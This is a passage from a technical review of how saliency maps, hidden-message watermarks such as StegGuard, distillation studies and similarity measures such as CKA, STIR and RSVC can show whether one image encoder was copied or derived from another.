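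The published Jensen-Shannon scores also do not follow the paper's formula, given above. Under that formula, the score is always at least (1 + CSS)/2, which is 0.94 in this case. The published scores instead fit a version that takes the square root of the divergence and uses natural logarithms. In that version, two maps with no overlap score 0.17, not 0, so the published scores are not comparable with those from a study that used the formula as written.

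In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied the same five saliency methods to every network, so differences in method could not explain differences between architectures. They trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, then used Spearman correlation to compare maps between separately trained networks of the same architecture and between an Inception-v3 and a DenseNet-121. Two separately trained Inception-v3 networks produced visibly different maps with every method. Across the two architectures, Grad-CAM's maps were the most alike, and the maps from SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients were the least alike.

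Grad-CAM's maps also changed the most when the researchers randomised the weights, so their similarity is unlikely to come only from outlines in the X-ray. The two networks may still have relied on different evidence, because Grad-CAM's coarse grid and the similar position of the lungs in every X-ray both raise the correlation. The other methods produce finer maps, in which small shifts and noise lower it. Since even independent encoders' Grad-CAM maps will agree fairly well, it is harder to tell a copied encoder from an independent one with this method.

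### Consistency as measured by a classifier

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) reported an often-quoted consistency of about 33% for retrained networks. They trained the same architecture repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the order of the training images or the dropout rate (the share of units randomly switched off during training). They used SHAP and integrated gradients, not Grad-CAM. They rejected cosine similarity because they considered it too insensitive to small but important changes.

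Instead, they trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, to tell from a map which of two networks it came from. If M is the classifier's accuracy, the consistency of the two networks is

C = 1 − 2 |M − 0.5|

averaged over the pairs of networks. If the classifier can only guess, M is 0.5 and the consistency is 1. If it is always right, the consistency is 0. A consistency of 33% therefore means that the classifier was right about 83% of the time. It does not mean that a third of the highlighted regions matched.

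| Network and task | Method | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, chest X-rays | SHAP | 33% |
| DenseNet-121, chest X-rays | Integrated gradients | 17% |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | SHAP | 7% |
| ResNet-18, handwritten digits | SHAP | 0% |
| Support vector machine, handwritten digits | SHAP | 94% |

The support vector machine is an older kind of classifier whose training involves much less randomness. The retrained DenseNets had almost the same accuracy, about 76%. Watson and colleagues conclude that networks trained in slightly different ways learn to use different features.

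The score doesn't measure how large those differences are. Suppose two encoders have identical maps, except that one always adds a faint spot in the same corner. The classifier can tell the maps apart from that corner alone, so the consistency is 0 although the maps correlate almost perfectly. The score can also be too high, because the classifier's input doesn't include which image each map belongs to. If encoder B's map for each photograph were encoder A's map for the next photograph in the set, the two collections would contain the same maps. The classifier could then do no better than chance, and the consistency would be 1 even if the encoders' maps differed for every photograph.

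These results do not conflict with the high correlations for birds and faces, because retrained networks can highlight broadly the same object while their maps still differ in small, regular ways that a classifier can detect. A low consistency score would not rule out that a suspected model is a copy, since light fine-tuning could also produce such differences.

### Agreement between robust networks

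Jones and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, found that networks with different architectures became more similar as training made them more robust to adversarial changes. One of their measures compares saliency maps directly. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula, which takes the absolute gradient of a class score at every pixel, calculates the cosine similarity between the two networks' maps, and averages over all images and classes.

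Absolute values are never negative, so the cosine similarity between two networks' absolute gradients is high even when the gradients are unrelated. If both networks' gradients were independent, normally distributed noise, it would average about 0.64 (2/π). A score is therefore not informative on its own. A rise in the score with robustness is informative if this baseline stays the same, but the baseline may well shift because it depends on how evenly the gradients are spread over the pixels.

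Jones and colleagues also found that ordinary images make networks look more alike than they are, because features tend to occur together. A dog's fur and ears usually appear in the same picture, so a network that uses the fur and another that uses the ears respond to the same images. To separate such features, the researchers start from an unrelated picture and alter it until one network's embedding of it nearly matches its embedding of a target photograph. The altered picture then contains mainly the features that network uses, so any other features a second network relies on will be missing. By this measure, ordinary networks were much less similar than researchers had commonly assumed.

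A later study, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025), limits how far the finding about robustness extends. It compared the embeddings and predictions, not the saliency maps, of all pairs of networks at each level of robustness, and used a permutation test to judge the trends. On ImageNet, the embeddings became more alike as robustness increased, by all four measures of similarity. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one measure showed a significant trend for ordinary images. As robustness increased, the networks' predictions agreed less often on ordinary images but more often on the altered pictures.

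How much agreement to expect between independent encoders therefore depends on how they were trained and on the test images. If the original encoder is adversarially robust, the independent encoders in the comparison should be too. Otherwise, agreement caused by robust training may look like evidence of copying.

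## Evidence from copied, fine-tuned and distilled encoders

Agreement between independent encoders is informative only when compared with agreement between related ones. StegGuard includes a small direct comparison of the two. Studies of fine-tuning and distillation include larger comparisons, though mostly with classifiers.

### How StegGuard recognises a copy

Companies that sell access to an encoder often return only embeddings. A customer can still copy the encoder by extraction, sending it many images and training a new network to output the same embeddings. An insider can steal the weights and disguise the encoder by fine-tuning it or by pruning it, which removes the neurons with the smallest weights. Ren and colleagues designed StegGuard to detect both kinds of theft.

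StegGuard's hiding network adds 64 random bits to a photograph, and its reading network tries to recover them from the encoder's embedding. Training adjusts both networks but not the encoder, and minimises

loss = image error + 0.7 × message error

The image error is the mean squared difference between the clean and modified photographs, and the message error is the mean squared difference between the hidden and recovered bits.

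To test a suspect, the owner sends it 1,000 modified photographs and runs the reading network on the embeddings that come back. If the share of wrong bits is below a threshold, the owner concludes that the suspect is a copy. Guessing would give 50% wrong bits. The three original encoders had these error rates:

| Original encoder | Architecture | Training images | Training method | Share of wrong bits |
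|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ResNet-50 | ImageNet (50 categories) | SimCLR | 0.14 |
| B | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 0.10 |
| C | ViT-B | ImageNet (50 categories) | MAE | 0.18 |

Even the highest rate, 0.18, means about 12 wrong bits out of 64. Random guessing would do that well on fewer than one image in a million.

Independent encoders had error rates near 50%, including those that differed from the original in a single training setting such as the batch size or the learning rate. Extracted copies transmitted the message with much lower error rates, even when their architecture differed from the original's. The statistical tests gave p-values of 10⁻⁸ or lower for extracted copies and 0.89 or higher for independent encoders. Fine-tuning raised the error rate, especially when it used a different dataset, but the rate levelled off at around 80 epochs (passes through the training images)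 and stayed low enough to identify the copy. Pruning had little effect until it removed about 40% of the neurons.

An error rate of 50% doesn't show that an independent encoder uses different features or responds to different parts of the image. The reading network learns which components of the embedding carry the message, and it could fail because an independent encoder may hold the same information in other components. If a thief rotated all of a copy's embeddings in the same way, for example, the reading network would probably fail, but every distance between embeddings would stay the same, and so would the distance map. Ren and colleagues found that the test still worked on shuffled embeddings, but they shuffled only 5% of each one.

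In later work, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *TraceGuard*, use hidden messages to trace which authorised user leaked an encoder.

### The heatmap figure

To explain why StegGuard works, Ren and colleagues show twelve distance maps. The original encoder's map is hottest in the upper right corner of the image. The hot regions are in a similar place for three copies and in quite different places for four independent encoders. The last four maps show the original after 25, 50, 70 and 100 epochs of fine-tuning. At first the hot region stays in roughly the same place, and then it gradually moves away.

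The paper concludes that similar encoders have "similar feature extraction capabilities for stego images" (images that carry a hidden message), and that very different encoders cannot accurately extract the features in those images.

The result for the copies is interesting because extraction doesn't guarantee it. A thief trains the copy to match the original's pooled embeddings, which don't record where activations occur, so the copy could produce the same channel averages from other parts of the image. A fine-tuned encoder starts with the original's weights, so its map should change little at first.

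The independent encoders' saliency maps were not hot in the upper right corner. This also rules out the simple explanation that the hidden message is strongest there and every encoder responds wherever the pixels change most.

But the figure is the only evidence about the maps. The paper gives no similarity scores, no map from an encoder with random weights, and no count of how often the pattern appeared in other images. If each map's hottest point fell in a random quarter of the image, all three copies would match the original's quarter and all four independent encoders would miss it in about one image in 200, or about five of the 1,000 query images. Nothing suggests that the researchers searched for a good example, but without a rule for choosing the image, a reader can't rule out that the pattern arose by chance.

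Scores over many images would address this. With three copies and four independent encoders, a permutation test could reach a p-value as low as 1/35, or about 0.03.

The maps don't fully support the conclusion about feature extraction, because the hiding network fits its messages to the original encoder. High saliency in a different region also doesn't show that an encoder extracts features inaccurately.

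One could check this by training a second pair of hiding and reading networks on one of the independent encoders and redrawing all the maps with the new pair's messages. If the copies' maps still matched the original's, the similarity would not depend on using messages made for the original.

The paper's ownership test needs only embeddings, which a paid service returns, but its distance map needs gradients and activations from inside the encoder. The owner of the original can't get these from a suspect encoder that runs on someone else's servers. The owner could still run the test that restores the clean image region by region, since it also needs only embeddings.

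### Small edits that move the map

Two closely related encoders can have different saliency maps, because even a small edit to an encoder can noticeably change its maps. *Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) provides an example. Its method, EncoderLock, makes an encoder useless for a prohibited task but keeps it working for others. It changes only weights that matter to the prohibited task and matter little to the permitted one. In tests on datasets of digits, the version that uses labelled examples of the prohibited task changed less than 0.08% of the weights on average.

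In another test, the permitted task was to recognise ten ordinary ImageNet classes and the prohibited one was to recognise military vehicles. The researchers trained a new classifier on top of the altered ResNet-18 each time, as someone misusing it would. Accuracy on military vehicles fell from 60.55% to 11.48%, while accuracy on the permitted classes fell only from 96.59% to 94.17%.

Grad-CAM maps from the last convolutional layer changed in a similar way. For a photograph of a tank, the original encoder's map highlighted the main gun barrel. After the edit, the map highlighted the track, and the classifier chose the wrong kind of vehicle. The map changed much less for a photograph of a springer spaniel, which is one of the permitted classes.

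Weaker versions of the lock fit this pattern. One that used synthetic pictures of military vehicles, made from human-written prompts, left accuracy at 41.81%, and its map still covered useful parts such as the barrel. When an AI system wrote and refined the prompts, accuracy fell to 23.69% and the map became vague.

These are single examples, and Ding and colleagues give no similarity scores for the maps. Each encoder had its own classifier and the predictions differed, so the retrained classifier may account for some of the change. Still, the tank and the spaniel show that two closely related encoders can have similar maps for one kind of image and different maps for another, so a comparison that used only spaniels would miss the edit.

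### Fine-tuning CLIP for clearer maps

Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, changed an encoder's maps on purpose while trying to preserve its embeddings. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet photographs, without captions, and left the text encoder alone. For each photograph x, training minimises the largest value that a small adversarial change d can give to

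½ ||average of f_new(x + z + d) − f_old(x)||² − h(d)

Here f_old is the original encoder, f_new is the fine-tuned one, z is the random noise being averaged over, and h(d) is a penalty that keeps the change small. The first term is half the squared distance between two embeddings, as in a distance map, but the embeddings come from two versions of the encoder. Comparing them directly makes sense because the new version starts as an exact copy of the old one. Training needs the noise because without it the distance and its gradient would both be zero at first, as they are for a distance map of an unmodified image.

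The text encoder remains usable because fine-tuning that moves an image embedding by at most λ changes its similarity to any text by at most λ. This bound holds because CLIP measures similarity as the dot product of the image and text embeddings, and the text embedding has length 1.

The researchers then tested how often the highest-scoring point of a map fell on the object the text described. They used a ViT-B/16 encoder and 12,419 images with outlined objects. The target was the similarity to a text prompt in one set of tests, and the output of a new linear classifier trained on the frozen encoder in the other.

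| Mapping method and target | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, text prompt | 25.77% | 71.15% |
| Grad-CAM, text prompt | 51.00% | 73.98% |
| Grad-ECLIP, text prompt | 86.61% | 87.40% |
| Plain gradient, linear classifier | 27.75% | 65.79% |
| Grad-CAM, linear classifier | 33.29% | 33.59% |

The apparent effect of fine-tuning depends a lot on how the maps are made. Grad-CAM improves by 23 points with a text prompt but hardly at all with the linear classifier. The original and fine-tuned encoders look very different with plain gradients but score almost the same with Grad-ECLIP. This suggests that the original encoder was already using the object, and that much of the improvement with other methods came from cleaner gradients. Fine-tuning probably does make gradients cleaner, because Gong and colleagues show that it approximately penalises large input gradients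 and pushes small ones towards zero.

Differences between implementations can be larger than the gain from fine-tuning. In a similar test by Zhao and colleagues, Grad-CAM scored 18.5% for the original CLIP, not 51%.

These scores measure how well each map locates an object, not how similar the two encoders' maps are. For example, both maps can peak on a dog, one on its head and the other on its tail. But when the share of maps that peak on the object rises from 51% to 74%, the peak must have moved in at least 23% of the images.

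The embeddings changed too, so the fine-tuned encoder isn't a perfect substitute for the original. In a larger CLIP model, the same strength of fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on datasets outside ImageNet from 72.95% to 60.99%. On satellite images, accuracy fell from 62.65% to 18.56%. The weakest setting lowered the average only to 70.11%.

Fine-tuning for a different task can have a much smaller effect. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) compares encoders tuned for classification with encoders tuned on captions. The caption-tuned encoders' maps are more concentrated and include less background, but the paper describes the differences as subtle. It also cautions that saliency methods don't establish what caused a prediction.

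StegGuard's maps changed gradually over 100 epochs, while CLIP's changed substantially after two. The number of epochs alone is a poor guide to how much of the original map should remain, because an epoch on ImageNet covers over a million images and the CLIP training also targets gradients directly.

### Do distilled students inherit their teacher's maps?

Extraction is a kind of knowledge distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Developers mostly use distillation to make smaller models. Since the teacher is known, distillation studies can test whether a student inherits its teacher's saliency maps on far more images than StegGuard's figure shows.

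Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained a teacher, a distilled student and an independent student to classify ImageNet photographs. For 5,000 test images, they drew each network's Grad-CAM map for the correct class and counted how often the teacher's map was closer, by cosine similarity, to the distilled student's than to the independent student's. They tested a ResNet-50 teacher with ResNet-18 students and a VGG-19 teacher with VGG-11 students.

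When the distilled student learned from the teacher's class probabilities or final features, its map was closer to the teacher's than an independent student's map was in clearly more than half of the images. The effect was smaller when the student copied an intermediate layer. As a control, the researchers compared two independent students with different random seeds, and each one's map was closer to the teacher's in about half of the images.

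This is much stronger evidence that copying can make maps more alike than StegGuard's figure is, but it doesn't show how much more alike. If the teacher's map had a similarity of 0.81 to the distilled student's and 0.80 to the independent student's on every image, the distilled student would be closer on 100% of images.

Students also inherited some of the teacher's responses to modified images, which matters for distance maps. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to ignore colour changes, then trained students without showing them such changes. After a colour change, the teacher predicted the same class for 92.5% of images, a student trained independently for 71.3%, and a student trained on the teacher's class probabilities for 82.1%. Students did considerably worse when their teacher had not learned to ignore colour.

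Adversarial images gave a similar result. Images made to fool the ResNet-50 teacher fooled the independent student 44.2% of the time and the distilled students 48% to 52% of the time. For the VGG networks, adversarial images made for an unrelated ResNet-18 fooled distilled and independent students about equally often. The distilled students had therefore inherited weaknesses specific to their teacher rather than become easier to fool in general. The same could hold for copies and StegGuard's messages. When the teacher was a vision transformer and the student a ResNet, distillation did not clearly change how often the adversarial images fooled the student.

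### Two teachers with different maps

The students in that experiment may have resembled their teacher because distillation changes maps in a general way, not because they copied that particular teacher. *Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that helps separate the two explanations. It used two ResNet-50 teachers. One had learned to keep its map's heat inside a box around the object, and the other to make its map overlap as much of the box as possible. Each then taught ResNet-18 students. All the models were B-cos networks, whose design provides its own heatmaps.

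| Network | Heat inside the box, first teacher | Heat inside the box, second teacher | Overlap with the box, first teacher | Overlap with the box, second teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 75.7 | 65.0 | 21.3 | 49.7 |
| Student that copied outputs | 60.1 | 58.9 | 31.6 | 35.7 |
| Student that copied outputs and maps | 71.1 | 60.3 | 24.8 | 45.7 |

The teachers differ by 10.7 points in heat inside the box, while the students that copied only outputs differ by 1.2. In overlap, the teachers differ by 28.4 points and these students by 4.1. The students therefore inherited only about a tenth to a seventh of the difference between their teachers.

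A student trained without a teacher scored 50.0 for heat inside the box and 29.0 for overlap. Both distilled students scored about 10 points higher for heat inside the box, so distillation changed their maps, but in nearly the same way whichever teacher they had. The first teacher's student scored 31.6 for overlap, which is further from its teacher's 21.3 than the 29.0 of the student without a teacher.

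A study of copying therefore also needs copies of a different original as a control. Ren and colleagues included such copies when they tested the hidden messages, and the reading network could not recover the bits from them. But their heatmap figure compares copies of the original only with independently trained encoders.

Another experiment shows that a student can give the right answers for different reasons than its teacher. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used training photographs of land birds and water birds in which the background always matched the kind of bird. The teacher had learned to use the bird and ignore the background, but its students could match its answers by using either one. In the example maps, a student highlighted the background where the teacher highlighted the bird.

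The researchers then tested students with four other architectures on birds against the opposite background. The students' accuracy was only 20.5% to 27.5%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they must have relied heavily on the background. A thief who extracts an encoder using a narrow set of images could end up with a copy like these students. Its embeddings would match the original's on those images, but its saliency maps might not.

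### Copying the maps as well

The last row of the table comes from students that also learned to match their teacher's maps. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues add a second term to the usual distillation loss:

loss = output difference + λ (1 − cosine similarity of the two maps)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. With this loss, the students' difference in heat inside the box was 10.8 points, almost the same as their teachers'. The difference in overlap was 20.9 points, about three quarters of the teachers'. Matching Grad-CAM maps also raised the four students' accuracy on birds against the opposite background, but only to between 32.2% and 37.8%. The maps helped, but the students evidently still used the background.

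Map matching can even transfer traces of the teacher's architecture. When an image shifts by a few pixels, a vision transformer's saliency map changes in a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels, the width of its patches. A student transformer trained to match only the outputs of a convolutional teacher kept this pattern. When it was also trained to match the teacher's maps, its pattern repeated every 4 pixels, like the teacher's.

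The same idea works without a class score. *XD-RCDepth* (2025) trains a small network to estimate depth from camera and radar data, and matches its Grad-CAM style maps to a teacher's. These maps can use the average predicted depth as their target. An embedding distance could presumably serve as the target too, so someone with access to the original encoder's gradients could train another encoder to imitate its saliency maps for that distance.

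Copying a teacher's internal layers can also make a student's heatmaps more like the teacher's. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, correlated the heatmaps of a ResNet-18 teacher with those of smaller students trained to recognise wading birds, using patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Students that copied only the outputs matched the teacher less well than students that also copied the relevant parts of its internal layers, and the gap was wider when the students had 25% of the training images instead of 80%. In some photographs, only the student trained with the paper's own layer-matching method still relied on the bird's head and beak.

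*Wasserstein Distance Rivals Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Knowledge Distillation* (2024) also finds that the distillation method affects how closely the student's Grad-CAM maps match the teacher's, but it shows only three images.

### Where the findings conflict

Several studies report that copies keep the original's answers but not its maps. *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (2020) shows networks that still label a picture correctly after distillation or pruning but highlight different regions. Adding a term to the training loss that preserves the maps largely prevents this. These examples don't measure how common the problem is, so they are compatible with Ojha and colleagues' finding that distilled maps are closer to the teacher's more often than not. They do conflict with any general rule that a copy's maps match the original's. StegGuard's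 messages survived moderate pruning, but Ren and colleagues show no maps of pruned encoders.

Researchers also disagree about what a difference between the maps means. In *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation*, Adhane, Dehshibi and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-50 students from a ResNet-50 teacher and compared the features that teacher and students extracted from the regions highlighted by Grad-CAM. The features were more alike in deep layers than in early ones. The students' maps covered the object at every layer, while the teacher's early maps spread over the whole image. Adhane and colleagues see this as an improvement and write that distillation "is not a simple feature copying process". Parchami-Araghi and colleagues instead treat a departure from the teacher's maps as a failure to copy the teacher faithfully.

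The evidence for improvement is weak. Adhane and colleagues score the relevance of features from 0 to 1 by their statistical dependence on the class labels, and most of the scores are below 0.05. At the last layer, a ResNet-18 taught by a much larger ResNet-101 scored 0.0052, a ResNet-18 without a teacher scored 0.0063, and one with a medium-sized network as an intermediate teacher scored 0.0082. All three scores are close to zero, though Adhane and colleagues conclude that a large difference in size between teacher and student hinders the transfer.

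When a suspected copy's map differs from the original's, the copy may have learned better features, learned a shortcut from a narrow set of images, or simply have different gradients, as the fine-tuned CLIP encoder does. Removing or restoring the highlighted regions in the images given to both encoders can help distinguish these cases.

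## What matching maps say about shared features

When a suspected copy's saliency map matches the original's, and both maps are faithful, the match is direct evidence only that the two encoders rely on the same region of the image. It is not direct evidence that they extract the same features there, such as an object's colour or its shape, or that one encoder derives from the other. Even when both maps are exactly right, two encoders can extract different features from the same region, or the same features from different regions. Ren and colleagues went beyond this evidence when they concluded from StegGuard's heatmaps that the two encoders work alike.

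### Same region, different features

Suppose four images each show one object in the top-left cell of a 2 by 2 grid. The object is red or blue, and round or square. Two encoders each have a single channel, which is 4 or −4 at the object and 0 elsewhere, so the pooled embedding is 1 or −1. The sign depends on the object's colour in one encoder and on its shape in the other.

| Image | Colour encoder | Shape encoder |
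|---|---|---|
| Red, round | 1 | 1 |
| Red, square | 1 | −1 |
| Blue, round | −1 | 1 |
| Blue, square | −1 | −1 |

Covering the object sets every activation to zero. For a red object, this lowers the colour encoder's embedding by 1, so the channel weight is −0.5. The activation falls by 4, so the change-weighted map is 2 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. For a blue object, the weight and the change in activation both have the opposite sign, so the map is the same. The shape encoder also produces this map for all four images. The two encoders' maps therefore match perfectly, even though knowing one encoder's output doesn't help predict the other's.

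A more specific change to the image would distinguish the two encoders. Repainting a red object blue moves the colour encoder's embedding by 2 but doesn't move the shape encoder's, so only the colour encoder's map shows a response. Choosing which property to change is difficult, because a real encoder may represent thousands.

### Same features, different regions

Suppose an encoder has two channels, and a modification raises channel 1 by 2 at the bottom right and channel 2 by 1 at the top left. The channel means rise by 0.5 and 0.25, and the weights are 0.25 and 0.125. A second encoder is identical except that a final layer multiplies the second component of the embedding by 4.

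| Change-weighted map | Top left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|
| First encoder | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Second encoder | 2 | 0.5 |

The saliency peak moves from one corner to the other, even though the two embeddings hold the same information. Any linear classifier that works on the first embedding also works on the second once we divide one of its weights by 4.

Both maps are correct, and the second encoder's squared distance depends mostly on the top left because multiplying a component by 4 multiplies its contribution to the squared distance by 16. This matters to someone who searches for similar images by Euclidean distance, but much less to someone who trains a classifier on the embedding. Someone who stole an encoder could also disguise it by adding a layer that rescales components this way, which takes no training.

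### Which changes leave the map alone

Let Δ be the modified embedding minus the clean one. If a matrix M multiplies every embedding, the squared distance becomes ΔᵀMᵀMΔ, so M affects the distance map only through MᵀM. For a rotation or reflection, MᵀM is the identity matrix and the map does not change. Multiplying all components by the same constant only rescales the map, and adding a fixed vector to every embedding has no effect because it cancels in the subtraction. Other linear changes can alter which parts of the image the map highlights, as the factor of 4 did.

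Crabbé and van der Schaar compute a map from an image's own embedding. Rotating the embedding also leaves this map unchanged, but adding a fixed vector to the embedding changes it, because the map's proxy is the embedding itself.

Researchers disagree about which changes to an embedding should count as no difference. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues describe an argument for ignoring any invertible linear change, because the next linear layer could undo it. The objections are that training is sensitive to such changes, and that every pair of full-rank embeddings would count as equivalent when the embeddings have more components than there are images. A ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 numbers, so a test on 1,000 images has this problem. A linear readout should therefore always be tested on images that weren't used to fit it.

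A distance map does not change under invertible linear transformations of the embeddings if its target is ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ, where S is the covariance of the encoder's embeddings over ordinary photographs. In the example, both encoders would then have the same map. However, this target gives directions in which the embeddings hardly vary, which may be mostly noise, as much weight as the main ones. The target follows from the algebra and needs testing on real encoders.

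### Comparing the embeddings with CKA

The most common direct comparison of embeddings is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Write R for the table of the first encoder's embeddings, with one row per image, and R' for the second encoder's table for the same images. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

CKA(R, R') = ||R'ᵀR||² / (||RᵀR|| × ||R'ᵀR'||)

where ||·|| is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator compares every component of one embedding with every component of the other, so the embeddings can have different lengths. The score runs from 0 to 1.

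For the colour and shape encoders, the sum over the four images is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the CKA is 0 even though their maps are identical. CKA therefore detects a difference that the maps miss. But like the distance map, it can also change when the same features are only transformed linearly. In the two-channel example, if the components are uncorrelated and vary equally, multiplying one by 4 lowers the CKA to 0.75.

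CKA can also be far too high. For random embeddings of lengths d and d' over N images, it is about √(dd') / √((N + d)(N + d')). Two random embeddings of ResNet-50's length would score about 0.67 on 1,000 images. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows this with random tables of 1,024 rows and up to 250,000 columns, and finds that a debiased version of CKA detects no similarity. The bias is smaller for real embeddings because their components are correlated. Still, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), which concerns language models, reports that ordinary CKA rose when the researchers added noise or shuffled the data so that no real correspondence remained.

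An estimate of CKA can also be too low. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) proves that an estimate based on samples of both the inputs and the units can be arbitrarily small even when the representations are perfectly aligned. This mainly affects brain recordings, since an encoder's whole embedding is usually available.

Even a correct CKA score can miss differences that matter. In their study of robust networks, Klabunde and colleagues split ImageNet photographs by whether two networks predicted the same class. The embeddings had higher similarity scores on the photographs where the predictions disagreed, according to CKA and the other global measures. Only a measure based on each image's ten nearest neighbours gave slightly lower scores for those photographs.

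### Shared blind spots and shared weaknesses

Two encoders that use the same features should also ignore the same changes. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) base a measure called STIR on this idea in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. Like Jones and colleagues, they alter images until each one's embedding in a reference network nearly matches that of a real photograph, but they start from random pixels. They then use CKA to compare a second network's embeddings of the photographs and the artificial images.

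The table shows results for pairs of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. "Robust" networks had adversarial training.

| Pair | CKA between networks | STIR, first as reference | STIR, second as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, standard | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Robust, robust | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Robust, standard | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The two standard networks are nearly identical by CKA, but each responds to many image changes that don't affect the other. Nanda and colleagues argue that any measure that only compares outputs on a fixed set of images has this limitation, because finding out which changes don't affect a network requires changing its input. They also tested a harsher version of STIR, using artificial images chosen to produce the same output in the reference network but outputs as different as possible in the second. Every pair of networks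 then scored below 0.1, including the two robust ones, so a high STIR score describes typical images and not the worst case.

Ordinary STIR needs gradients only from the reference network, so an encoder's owner could generate the images locally and send them to a rival's embedding service. If both encoders are robust, a high score would be weak evidence of copying, because separately trained robust encoders also reach 0.93.

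Adversarial transfer compares weaknesses instead. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* defines its score, SAT, using the images that both networks classify correctly:

SAT(A, B) = log of the average of two percentages: how often images made to fool A also fool B, and how often images made to fool B also fool A

A tiny minimum value prevents taking the logarithm of zero. If 30% of A's adversarial images fool B and 20% of B's fool A, their average is 25%, so the score is log 25, or about 3.2. Two identical networks and a perfect attack would give log 100, about 4.6. Among the architectural features in the study, the basic type, such as convolutional network or transformer, contributed most to the score. The first layer's design mattered about as much as the activation function.

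SAT is useful here because attack transfer depends on the networks' input gradients, which are also used to compute many saliency maps. SAT needs class labels, but for encoders one could instead search for a small image change that moves A's embedding as far as possible, then measure how far the same change moves B's embedding, relative to the typical distance between B's embeddings of different photographs. Nobody appears to have validated such a score as a test of copying.

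### Comparing concepts

A similarity score for the whole embedding does not identify which features two encoders share. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier similarity studies, which mainly established whether models overlap. Several recent methods try to find these shared features, usually by breaking embeddings into "concepts" that researchers can illustrate with example images.

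Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, describe heatmaps as answering "where" and concepts as answering "what". Their method, RSVC, works in four steps:

1. Cut images of one class into patches and run the patches through both networks.
2. Split the first network's activations into ten concepts, each with a strength for every patch.
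3. Fit a sparse linear formula that predicts those strengths from the second network's activations.
4. Correlate the predicted strengths with the real ones. A low correlation means that the second network lacks the concept, at least in a form that a linear formula can read.

Researchers tested RSVC by training two ResNet-18s on bird photographs, some with a small pink square pasted at a random position. For the first network, the square appeared only on common eiders, in 70% of their pictures. For the second, it appeared in half the pictures of every species, so it didn't help identify the bird. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first network, and the second network's activations predicted that concept with a correlation of about zero. Other concepts remained similar between the networks.

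In ordinary networks, most concepts had a similarity above 0.6, but some important ones did not. A ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell that a small vision transformer could not predict. The formula fitted to the transformer responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people. The two networks' heatmaps for "barbell" could both cover the middle of a picture of someone lifting one without revealing this difference.

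RSVC describes each network through its own concepts, which can hide a small difference between very similar networks. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, look for the difference directly. Their method, RDX, ranks all the other images by their distance from each image, separately for each encoder. If image j is the r-th nearest to image i in one encoder and the s-th nearest in the other, the difference is

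tanh( γ (r − s) / min(r, s) )

where γ is a constant and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. A move from rank 1 to rank 101 gives a ratio of −100, while a move from rank 500 to 600 gives only −0.2, so close neighbours dominate. RDX then groups images that are close together in one encoder and far apart in the other. For the colour and shape encoders, it would put the two red objects together on one side and the two round ones on the other.

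The researchers compared two stages of a small network trained on handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, one with 94% accuracy and the other with 98%. A standard concept method produced nearly the same pictures for both stages, because it displays the clearest examples of each concept and the stages differed on the unclear ones. RDX found the groups of digits that only the weaker stage treated as similar. RDX can also first apply a learned linear transformation to one encoder to make the two as similar as possible, as measured by CKA. This should remove differences like the factor of 4 and leave those that a linear transformation can't explain.

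RDX may be less useful when someone is trying to hide or imitate a difference. *Representational Difference Distillation* (2026) already uses RDX's calculation during training to focus a student network on the images where it disagrees with its teacher.

Another approach is to train one set of concepts for several encoders at once. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a few active entries in a long list of concepts. The paper reports some concepts common to all the encoders studied, such as curves and crosses, and others that are active only for DINOv2. According to the paper, joint training favours concepts that every encoder represents well, so the amount of overlap found is partly a result of the method.

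*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "sharing concepts": translation, where a researcher can convert one encoder's embedding into the other's through their concepts, and concept consistency, where the individual concepts match one to one. In the paper's experiments, training for either one did not reliably produce the other.

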